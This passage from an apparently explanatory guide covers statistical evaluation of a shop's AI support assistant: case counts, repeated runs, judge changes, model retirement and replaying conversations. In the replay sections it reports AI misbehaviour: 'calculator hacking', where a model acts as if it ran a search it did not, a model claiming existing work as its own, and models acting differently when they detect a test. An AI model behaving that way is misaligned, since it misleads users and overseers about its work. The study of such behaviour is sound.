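If 13% of verdicts change, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,100 cases:

n = 7.84 × (0.13 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,125

Without pairing, each version would need about 2,000 cases. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. For a 5-point difference, Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version, and the formula gives 400 at the shop's rate of changed verdicts. By the same formula, 200 cases can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

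Few teams will write 1,100 test cases for one prompt change. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping cases whose verdict is unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and nearly half the questions got the same verdict every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the verdicts that changed under one kind of compression and 89% under another. This method suits someone testing many slight variations of one model. The shop would be wise to keep its stable cases, because a new model or a rewritten prompt can break cases that small changes didn't affect.

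More cases also help less than their number suggests if they resemble each other. Suppose the shop's 200 cases consist of 40 situations, each written in five different ways. An assistant that misunderstands the 90-day rule may fail all five versions. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per situation and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same situation. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 cases give about as much information as 67 independent cases, and the margin of error on the pass rate grows from 5 to 8.6 percentage points.

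Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources using school maths problems generated from templates. Scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. For coding tasks from the same software project it was only about 0.03, so sharing a source doesn't always matter much. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, correcting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

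A set with very few sources can't show how much they differ. With ten templates, intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised that to at least 93%. The shop could estimate ρ from its previous versions' results. To compare two versions, it can average the results for the five wordings of each situation and compare the 40 averages. Applying the McNemar test to individual wordings would count ten new failures as ten separate pieces of evidence when they might come from only two situations.

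### Running each case more than once

The other source of noise, variation between runs, can also be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each setup ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. A team that reports a gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each version may therefore be reporting only noise.

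Lowering the temperature didn't make the scores any steadier. At a temperature of zero, one model's ten scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20% at zero. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, and the shop should test its assistant at the setting its customers get.

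Averaging repeated runs is a better remedy, and Wang's measurements suggest that it helps a lot. In comparisons of two models on the same test, the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference typically had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing alone reduced that threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging reduced the threshold to between 2 and 4.

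To find out how much it would gain, the shop can run the old version twice. Suppose 8% of the verdicts differ between the two runs. If the new version is equally variable, run noise accounts for 0.08 of the variance of about 0.13 in the comparison, and the remaining 0.049 comes from cases that the versions really handle differently. With K runs of every case on each version, the number of cases needed to detect a 3-point gain is:

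n = 7.84 × (0.049 + 0.08 / K) / 0.03²

Running each case five times reduces the number of cases needed from about 1,100 to about 570, but no number of runs can bring it below about 430. With the existing 200 cases, five runs would reduce the smallest difference that the shop can reliably detect from 7 points to 5. Repeats save the work of writing and checking new cases, but 570 cases run five times take more than twice as much computing as 1,100 cases run once. If the shop has plenty of checked cases, it should add those before repeats.

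Running 200 cases five times each gives 1,000 results, but not 1,000 independent cases. For each case, the staff should calculate the share of passes under each version and subtract one from the other, then find the standard error of the 200 differences.

Researchers disagree about what a single run of each version can establish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that even a small p-value describes only the two runs and can't show that the methods differ. That seems too strict if random variation is independent from case to case. Such variation already contributes to the changed verdicts that the McNemar test counts, and Wang treats this combined noise as the right measure for single runs. The objection does hold when something affects a whole run, such as a slow server, leftover data from an earlier test or a model update that day. No test based on two runs can detect that.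 The shop can reduce the risk by alternating between the versions case by case instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

### Succeeding once or every time

Repeated runs also show how consistent the assistant is. Suppose it handles the kettle case correctly on 75% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (*pass@k*, with k = 3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (*pass^k*) is 0.75³, or about 42%.

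Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five suggested fixes and keep the one that works. The owner of a leaking kettle asks only once, so it doesn't help her if another attempt would have produced a refund. The ordinary pass rate measures how many customers the assistant serves correctly, while pass^k measures how consistently it treats people with the same problem. Three customers with leaking kettles would all get their refunds only 42% of the time.

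Multiplying an average pass rate by itself gives the wrong answer for a whole suite, because cases differ in difficulty. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average run. Raising that to the fifth power suggests that it would solve only 10% of them five times in a row, but the measured figure was 49%. It solved many tasks every time and others almost never. The correct method estimates the probability for each case and then takes the average. For a case that passed c of m runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k passing runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

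pass^k for one case = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If the kettle case passed four of five runs, C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4/10, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 40%. A team should also look at the individual cases, because an average pass rate of 75% can mean that a quarter of the cases fail every time or that every case fails a quarter of the time. The first pattern probably comes from specific faults that need repair, while the second comes from an unreliable assistant.

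### When a generic improvement does damage

Commey tested the effect of adding general advice that people expect to help any prompt. He ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on his own computer at a temperature of zero. He used three suites of 30 cases each, which tested extracting data in a strict format called JSON, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions on matters such as length and refusals. Simple code graded the replies.

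He compared a minimal baseline prompt with four additions: a short reminder to follow instructions, a list of generic rules after the user's request, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance that explicitly told the model to keep to each task's format and sources. The cells show cases passed out of 30:

| Suite and model | Baseline | Reminder | Generic rules | Full prompt | Guidance that keeps the format |
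|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Documents, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Documents, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules improved Qwen's extraction but made its answers from documents much worse. A developer who had tested only extraction would have concluded that the rules were an improvement.

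Thirty cases are enough to establish some of these changes. Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 on documents could include at most four fixes, because the baseline failed only four cases. Even with four fixes and 21 breaks, the McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.001, which holds up after allowing for the table's 24 comparisons with the baseline. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 isn't established, because even the strongest possible evidence, three breaks and no fixes, would give a p-value of 0.25. Qwen's drop from 26 to 21 isn't established either. Half of the document cases came from templates, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these calculations suggest.

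The original version of the experiment was even smaller, using only Llama 3, with 20 extraction cases and 15 in each of the other suites. The improved prompt lowered extraction from 100% to 90% and document answers from 93% to 80%, and raised instruction-following from 53% to 67%. Each change was a net difference of two cases, so none could have been significant. The extraction result later reversed in a larger suite of 30 cases, which includes the original 20. The baseline had passed all 20 but passed none of the 30. Adding cases can't explain why the original ones now failed, so the grading or the prompts must have changed too. A stricter check of the JSON format seems the most likely reason.

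The checks for document answers tested only for citation marks and expected words, so a failed reply may still have been true. Commey also wrote the prompts, cases and checks himself, ran each case only once per prompt, and used models far weaker than today's. The experiment still shows that one prompt change can improve one behaviour and damage another, so the shop should run its whole golden set after every prompt change. It doesn't show that generic rules are bad, since the same rules raised Llama's score on documents from 19 to 22.

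### Setting a pass rule

The shop should set its pass rule before anyone sees the new version's score, or people who like that version will be tempted to explain away its failures. A single limit, such as "the pass rate may not fall by more than 2 points", works badly on 200 cases. If 8% of verdicts change between identical runs, an unchanged assistant would fail that rule about one time in eight. Kübler and colleagues also object to fixed limits, because a 2-point limit would have missed the real loss of 0.79 points in their compressed model.

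The shop could use separate rules instead:

| What the shop checks | Rule | If the version breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 critical cases, ten runs each | No confirmed failure | Block the release |
| Regression suite | No case fails clearly more often than before | Repair, or accept in writing |
| All 200 cases | The interval rules out a drop of more than 3 points | Run more cases or repeats |
| New failures | Someone has read every one | Wait |
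| Cost and reply time | Within limits set beforehand | The product manager decides |

The critical cases cover failures the shop can't tolerate even once, such as revealing another customer's address or promising a refund it never issues. "Confirmed" means a person has checked the grader's verdict. If all 120 runs pass, the average failure rate on these cases is probably below 2.5%. That could still be too high for a privacy leak, so the product should also have a code check that stops such replies.

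Requiring every case in the regression suite to pass can block good releases. If each of 100 cases passes 99% of the time, all 100 will pass in only 37% of runs. When a case fails, staff can run it ten more times on each version and count every run, including the first, because rerunning it until it passes would hide real faults.

For the full set, the rule requires only that the new version be acceptably close to the old one, which is easier to establish than a gain. The new returns prompt has an interval of −2 to +8 points, so it meets this rule even though nobody has shown that it's better. That may be enough for a change with another advantage, such as a lower price, but not if the eight broken refund cases reveal a real fault. Commey treats all such limits as starting points that a team should adjust to the damage a failure would do, and a medical product would need a much smaller allowance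 than 3 points.

A new version can give better answers but be slower or more expensive. Anthropic suggests recording response time, tokens used, cost per task and error rates on the same fixed cases. If the new prompt raises the cost of a conversation from €0.04 to €0.05, the shop pays €100 more a week. A real gain of 3 points across its 10,000 weekly conversations would mean 300 more handled correctly, at about €0.33 each, which is probably less than a support agent's time would cost. If the real gain is only 1 point, each costs €1. For reply time, the shop should look at the slowest 5% of replies as well as the average, because an assistant that usually answers in three seconds but sometimes takes forty will lose customers even if its average looks acceptable.

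## Keeping the golden set useful as models and products change

A pass rule protects customers only while the test cases reflect what customers ask and what the shop's policy requires. Both change over time, as do the assistant and the judge.

### How a set goes stale

| Cause | What the scores look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask about new things | Steady, while random samples of conversations contain more failures | Count recent conversations that fit none of the set's tags |
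| The policy changes | Often no different | List the cases that depend on the changed rule |
| The assistant passes nearly everything | Every version is close to 100% | Count the cases that the current version still fails |
| The team tunes to the cases | Higher on tuning cases but not on held-back ones | Compare the two scores for each version |
| Cases leak into prompts or training data | Higher on old cases than on new ones like them | Write a twin of each case and run both |
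| Someone replaces the judge | A jump when the product hasn't changed | Grade the same stored replies with both judges |

Suppose the shop starts a repair service, and repairs soon make up 12% of conversations. The assistant handles 60% of these correctly and 88% of the rest, or about 85% overall. A golden set with no repair cases would still give a score of 88%. Someone who reads 100 random conversations probably won't notice three extra failures, but will notice a dozen conversations that match no tag.

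A policy change can be harder to detect because the outdated test case may still pass. If the shop extends its return period for unwanted goods from 30 days to 45, the toaster's owner should get a refund on day 41. But the test case contains a copy of the old help pages, so the assistant will probably still refuse the refund and pass the test. The shop can avoid this by tagging each case with the rules it depends on. When the return period changes, someone finds the cases with that tag, updates their help pages and expected behaviour, and adds boundary cases for days 45 and 46.

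Saturation makes a suite uninformative even before the score reaches 100%. If the current version fails five cases and a new version fixes all five without breaking any, the McNemar test still gives a p-value of 0.06. The current version has to fail at least six cases for a single run of each version to show an improvement at the usual 5% level. In the March 2026 results of *AI Agent Evaluations*, from the makers of the web framework Next.js, four of the coding agents passed between 14 and 18 of the 21 tasks without help. With AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for agents, all four passed every task, so that score can't be used to rank them.

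Anthropic describes an example of this problem at the code-review company Qodo. Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new test for agents.

Qodo's *When Your System Is an Agent, You Need a Different Benchmark* gives a different reason for the new test and doesn't mention Opus 4.5. The old test used 400 real code changes and produced a single score from 0 to 100. It stayed the same while the product grew from one model call into a group of specialised agents. The new test plants known faults in real code changes, then measures separately how many of the faults the system finds and how many of its reports are correct. Neither account gives the old scores, so the old test may have been saturated or may have measured the wrong tasks. A team in this position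 should find out which before it writes new cases, because harder single-attempt tasks wouldn't have shown Qodo how well a model handles long tasks.

Cases can leak when a developer pastes one into the system prompt as an example, or when a provider trains a model on conversations that include them. To look for a leak, the shop can write a twin for each of 40 cases, with different products, amounts and wording. If the assistant passes 38 of the originals but only 31 of the twins, there may be a leak, or the twins may be harder. To find out which, the staff can run both sets on a version from before the suspected leak. If that version does equally well on both, a leak is the more likely explanation. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, Forum AI publishes its standards but not its test sets, to keep AI companies from tuning their models to its tests.

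### What to run, add and retire

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends running the regression suite whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The shop should also run it after changes to the tools and on a fixed schedule, because providers don't announce every change they make.

When the assistant reliably passes a case in the capability suite, the case can move to the regression suite, a step Anthropic calls "graduating". The shop needs a rule that makes it unlikely for a case to move because of lucky passes. If the assistant handles a case correctly 80% of the time, it has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row but only a 3.5% chance of passing 15. So the shop could run each case five times on three successive versions and move it only if the assistant passes all 15 runs.

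Moving passed cases lowers the capability score even though the assistant is no worse. If it passes 24 of 40 cases (60%) and 12 of the passed cases move, it then passes 12 of the remaining 28 (43%).

New cases come from the regular reading of conversations. Some should be failures, and others should be random recent conversations, so that the set keeps up with what customers ask. Old cases should leave the set when they test something the shop no longer does. DoorDash plans something similar for DashBench, the test for its code-review agent: it intends to retire stale code changes and continuously add new ones so that the test keeps up with the company's code. A new version's failure is never a reason to retire a case, unless someone finds that the case itself is wrong. The shop should archive retired cases and record every change with its reason:

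| Case | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking kettle, day 41 | Moved to the regression suite | 15 passes in 15 runs over three versions |
| Unwanted toaster, day 41 | Now expects a refund | Return period extended to 45 days |
| Repair quote that never arrived | Added to the capability suite | Three failures in November's sample |
| Gift-wrapping for an order | Retired | The shop stopped offering it |

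Someone has to own this work. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it worked best for a central team to own the shared infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases and run the evaluations themselves. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute cases, using Claude Code for the programming. Anthropic doesn't describe the arrangements that worked less well, and few companies have enough AI products to need a central team. At the shop, the support expert could own the expected behaviours and an engineer could own the code that runs the tests. A developer whose change fails a case shouldn't be able to retire that case without someone else's agreement.

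### Growing the set together with the prompt

Developers change prompts much more often than they update their tests. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners whose products included banking chatbots and software that summarises call-centre conversations. All five constantly revised their products, mostly by editing prompts. Their test cases were often just a list in a shared document. One described three developers who spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the results looked good. Another said a full human review was practical only about once a month.

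Lee and Kahng built a tool that expands the test set as the user improves the prompt. It generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly. When the user marks a reply as wrong and gives a reason, the tool writes three similar inputs to see if the reason applies more widely. It then suggests a change to the prompt and runs the new version on every case collected so far, showing the old and new replies side by side.

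Sixteen university students used the tool and a simpler version of it, for up to ten minutes each, to write instructions for a model that moderates comments on a campus forum or a restaurant-review site.

| | Full tool | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Cases that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Model's agreement with the student (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

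The agreement scores come from 20 real comments that weren't in the students' test sets and that each student labelled afterwards, so the improvement isn't just a result of tuning to the test cases. But the simpler version also lacked suggestions for changing the prompt, and those suggestions, rather than the additional test cases, may explain why the students did better.

The same researchers ran a simulation with fixed rules in place of human users, which gives some evidence that the reasons and similar cases help. One round of the full procedure raised accuracy on the held-back comments from 40% to 50%, compared with 43% without those two steps. In a longer simulation, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy levelled off at about 59% after seven rounds.

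Neither experiment tested the method over months of use. One student noticed that the set would keep growing and wanted to hide cases whose responses hadn't changed. The shop could run those cases before each release instead of after every edit. A team that works this way also tunes its prompt to the whole set, so it needs separate held-back cases, as the researchers had.

### Comparing scores across revisions

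Suppose the assistant scored 92% on the first version of the golden set. The shop replaces 70 of the 200 cases, and the next version of the assistant scores 86% on the revised set. The staff rerun the old version on the revised set, and it scores 81%. The new version has therefore gained five points, even though its score is six points below the original 92%. The old version's drop from 92% to 81% shows how much harder the set has become.

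| Cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 130 core cases, in both sets | 120 (92%) | 121 (93%) |
| 70 retired cases | 64 (91%) | Not run |
| 70 added cases | 42 (60%) | 51 (73%) |
| First set | 184 (92%) | Not run |
| Revised set | 162 (81%) | 172 (86%) |

The 130 core cases make up 65% of the set, the share that Forum AI aims to keep fixed. Goldfarb and colleagues lock the core before each evaluation and don't change it in response to how models perform. A larger core gives a more precise trend but makes the set follow the product less closely. At the shop, the new version is about as good as the old one on the familiar requests in the core, and nearly all of the gain comes from the added cases. The five points could still be partly luck, so the staff need the same paired comparison as for any two versions.

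The added cases may also favour the new version. If they all came from the old version's failures, they test the old version's weaknesses but none of the faults the new version may have introduced. Taking some cases from random recent conversations reduces this bias. The staff should also rerun the old version on the added cases instead of counting the original failures. An assistant that gets a request wrong half the time will pass about half of such cases on the next run, even if nobody has changed it.

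The shop can add up the gains from several revisions, but the uncertainty grows with each one. If each comparison has a margin of 5 points, the sum of two gains has a margin of about 7 points, and the sum of four about 10. A 5-point gain on a hard set may also mean something different from a 5-point gain on an easy one. Rerunning an older version directly is safer, but requires keeping its prompt, search settings and tools. The shop should store each score with the versions of the test set and judge that produced it. In each comparison, DoorDash uses the same frozen cases and grading process for every configuration, so that score changes reflect the system rather than the test.

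### A new judge

The judge is usually a provider's model too, and replacing it can change every score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Older and newer versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals using the same instructions. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a small, specially chosen set, but the difference on a larger sample could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each one.

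Commercial models also shift. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the small set and 0.73 on a larger one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used models to mark essays. One update of Claude Sonnet moved the marks by 45 points, and the next moved them by 133 in the opposite direction, or about two-thirds of a grade step on each of the five marking criteria.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls before relying on it, and asking three questions in order:

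| Question | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do most items now get the same score? | Don't use the new judge |
| Does the new judge rank items differently, beyond its normal variation? | Grade everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the general level of the scores moved? | Adjust the scores |

They set the exact thresholds for these questions after seeing some of the results, so other teams should treat the thresholds as starting points. The first question also doesn't suit a pass-or-fail judge, since most replies from a good assistant should get the same verdict.

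The shop can instead use its 150 labelled replies and the 200 stored replies that the old judge has already graded. The old judge passed 156 of the 200 (78%), and the new one passes 142 (71%). The replies are identical, so the seven-point drop comes from the judge. On the labelled replies, the new judge passes 84 of the 100 good ones and fails 46 of the 50 bad ones. The same correction as before gives:

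true rate = (0.71 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.76 ≈ 83%

The old judge's corrected result was also 83%. Without this check, the shop might have blamed the drop on its last change to the assistant.

### When the provider changes the model

Providers also decide how long the assistant's own model will be available. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists deadlines for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, all within two weeks of each other. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

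Many developers don't switch models before the old one shuts down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change was 39 days late. In a sample that two people checked, 40% of the late changes were repairs to a failing product, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. The study covers public code, so companies with paying customers may do better, although popular projects were as late as obscure ones.

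Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of the changes were late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice. But replacing that service required a rewrite, which may also have made developers plan ahead.

Retiring a model doesn't always cause a visible error. One program that identified dog breeds had error-handling code, and after the model was shut down it answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Any test set with a second breed would have caught this. The developers mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite in only 4.5% of the descriptions of their changes, though some may have run tests without mentioning them.

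Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. xAI retired eight models on 15 May 2026, but their names still worked. In a notice quoted in FlareCanary's *xAI retired 8 Grok models on May 15*, xAI told developers that "you do not need to change your code to avoid breakage". FlareCanary warns that the cost and quality of the output changed anyway. Choosing a dated version usually prevents this, but according to Nanonets, Google redirected requests for a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a later one in May 2025 without telling developers.

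The shop can watch for silent changes by running 30 regression cases every day. If each case normally passes 98% of the time, four or more will fail by chance on about one day a year, so four failures are a good reason to investigate. If the pass rate drops to 80%, there is an 88% chance that at least four cases will fail on the first day. This check could miss a change that breaks only two or three cases completely, so the staff should also look at any case that fails two days in a row, which would happen by chance about four times a year.

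When a retirement is announced in advance, the shop should treat the new model like any other new version and run the whole golden set on it. The prompt may also need changes because its wording was tuned to the old model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio does this. It runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts for tasks that fail, and repeats this until all the tests pass. Then it runs a separate set of regression tests and adds to the first set if any fail. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, which would have used up Anthropic's minimum notice, but with this procedure a migration takes a couple of weeks. Rewriting prompts until every test passes can overfit them to the tests, so the shop should finish by running its held-back cases.

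*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) points out that a team replacing a model has an advantage over a team building a new product, because the old model shows what level of quality is acceptable. The shop loses that advantage on the shutdown date, so before then it should run the old model several times on the full golden set and store the replies. A future judge can grade those replies again, but the shop won't be able to run the old model on new cases. It can then compare the two models only on cases that were in the set before the shutdown, which is another reason to keep a large core.

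## Trying a new version on real conversations and real users

Once a new version has passed its tests, the shop knows how it handles 200 prepared cases. It doesn't yet know how the version copes with an ordinary week of messages or how customers react to it. The staff can find out in stages, exposing more people at each one:

| Stage | Who receives the new replies | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
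|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past conversations | Nobody | Failures that become more common on ordinary requests | Customers' reactions, faults in live servers |
| Use by staff | Employees | Odd tone, confusing steps, broken screens | Requests that employees never make |
| Limited release | 1% to 5% of customers | Crashes, tool errors, slow replies, common failures | Small changes in quality |
| A/B test | Up to half of customers | Changes in repeat contacts, refunds and cost | Slow effects, harm to a small group |
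| Full release | Everyone | Rare failures | Errors that customers don't notice |

Replay uses only computing time and gives the shop's staff a chance to find a false promise before it reaches customers. After the full release, hundreds of customers may already be waiting for money by the time the staff find it.

### Replaying past conversations

Replay takes a stored conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new version write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested how well this predicts a model's behaviour after release. The researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the candidate model answer them. Another model graded each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of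 the others dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. An automated audit also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on the list. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on live conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers forecast each later model's behaviour from conversations with the one before it. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April 2026. By then the model was already in use, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day.

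They compared replay with two simpler methods. One was to use a set of hard prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, but this set covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. The other was to assume every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. A "larger" change below means the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Comparison | Replay | Alternative |
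|---|---|---|
| Direction of larger changes, three releases | 12 of 13 right | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Direction of smaller changes, three releases | 8 of 14 right | Hard prompts: 9 of 14 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's live rate, nine categories | 6 | Hard prompts: 3 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's live rate, 11 categories with larger changes | 8 | Previous rate: 3 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's live rate, nine categories with smaller changes | 3 | Previous rate: 6 |

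Three of the hard prompts' six misses on larger changes were ties, because none of the models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts. The live rate changed by a factor of 2.5 or more in each of those three cases. Replay was right and the hard prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. Even if those five cases were independent, the McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.06, so replay's advantage is likely but not firmly established.

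Across all 20 categories, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so "no change" was hard to beat, and that replay did better where rates did move. But when a team decides on a release, it knows only which rates the replay predicts will move, not which ones actually will. In six categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of about two or more. The live rate then moved in the predicted direction in four and in the opposite direction in two. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to read the replayed conversations before acting on the number.

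The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The automated audit would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Replay can therefore reveal a failure and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it will be.

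To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the replay setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The shop can run the same check. If the current assistant cites the wrong refund policy in 3% of live replies but only 1% of replayed ones, the replay probably isn't using the same help pages or settings as the product. The shop should also replay both the current and new versions and compare the results, because a setup fault that affects both equally will largely cancel out.

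### What replay can and can't reach at the shop

Suppose the staff draw 2,500 customer messages at random from last week's 50,000 and have both versions answer them. This sample is large enough to detect a failure that rises from 1% to 2% of replies, which takes about 2,300 replies per version by the formula used earlier for ratings. Nobody has written expected answers for these messages, so the graders have to look for general failures, such as promising a refund that isn't in the order record.

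A failure that affects one reply in 10,000 would reach about five customers a week, but it has only a 22% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,500 replies. Replaying the whole week's conversations would raise the chance to 99% and cost roughly €400, assuming €0.04 per conversation. Even OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. For rare but serious failures, a team needs test cases designed to provoke them.

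The messages should be recent. The researchers found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt during that time may partly explain this. A shop that replays conversations from September, for example, will learn little about what customers ask in the week before Christmas.

Replay also stops after one reply. In the kettle conversation, the old version refused the customer, so she explained a second time that her kettle was broken. If the staff cut the conversation there, they test whether the new version can recover from a mistake it might never have made. And the stored conversation can't show how she would have responded to the new reply. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement in early attempts to simulate several turns, but its graders were looking for misbehaviour in single replies,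 and a customer's refund depends on the whole conversation.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Models may behave differently when they detect a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

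### Why tools are hard to replay

A reply that depends on tools also depends on the state of the world when the tools ran. If the new version looks up the kettle order today, staff may have refunded it since the original conversation. If the new version calls the real refund tool, the shop pays the refund twice. But if the replay returns stored tool results, it has nothing to return when the new version looks up something the old one didn't.

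Williams and colleagues worked on this problem using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. One such task can involve hundreds of tool calls. They had another model invent plausible tool results, then added information for it to use: the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they asked a judge model which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% with all the additions, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this same judge, and a result that looks realistic can still be wrong.

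The shop's tools are simpler. The shop can save a copy of its order records every night and run lookups on the copy from the right day, with a stand-in for the refund tool as in the golden set. It can also run the new version alongside the old one for a few days. Both versions would receive each customer's message and look up current order records, but only the old version's replies and refunds would go through.

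OpenAI now uses replay before releasing models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in replayed coding tasks, nearly always in minor ways, such as treating existing work as its own. The card also warns that the method is experimental and that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

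### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. This worked better than the age of the data would suggest. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, and they revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in live use.

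Individual forecasts could be far from the live rate, though. Sheahan and Carroll had to allow errors of up to a factor of 11 to cover 95% of them. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Testing on WildChat conversations is useful for an auditor who wants a rough comparison of general chatbots. It would do little for a shop, because hardly any WildChat users are trying to return a purchase. A few hundred of the shop's own recent conversations would be a better guide.

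### A limited release

After staff have tried the new version, the shop can give it to a few customers. If 5% of customers use it for three days, they will have about 214 conversations. A failure that affects 2% of conversations has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in them, and staff can read all 214 in about seven hours. They can also use code to count errors and slow replies. During this stage, the shop can require an employee to approve any refund above, say, €100.

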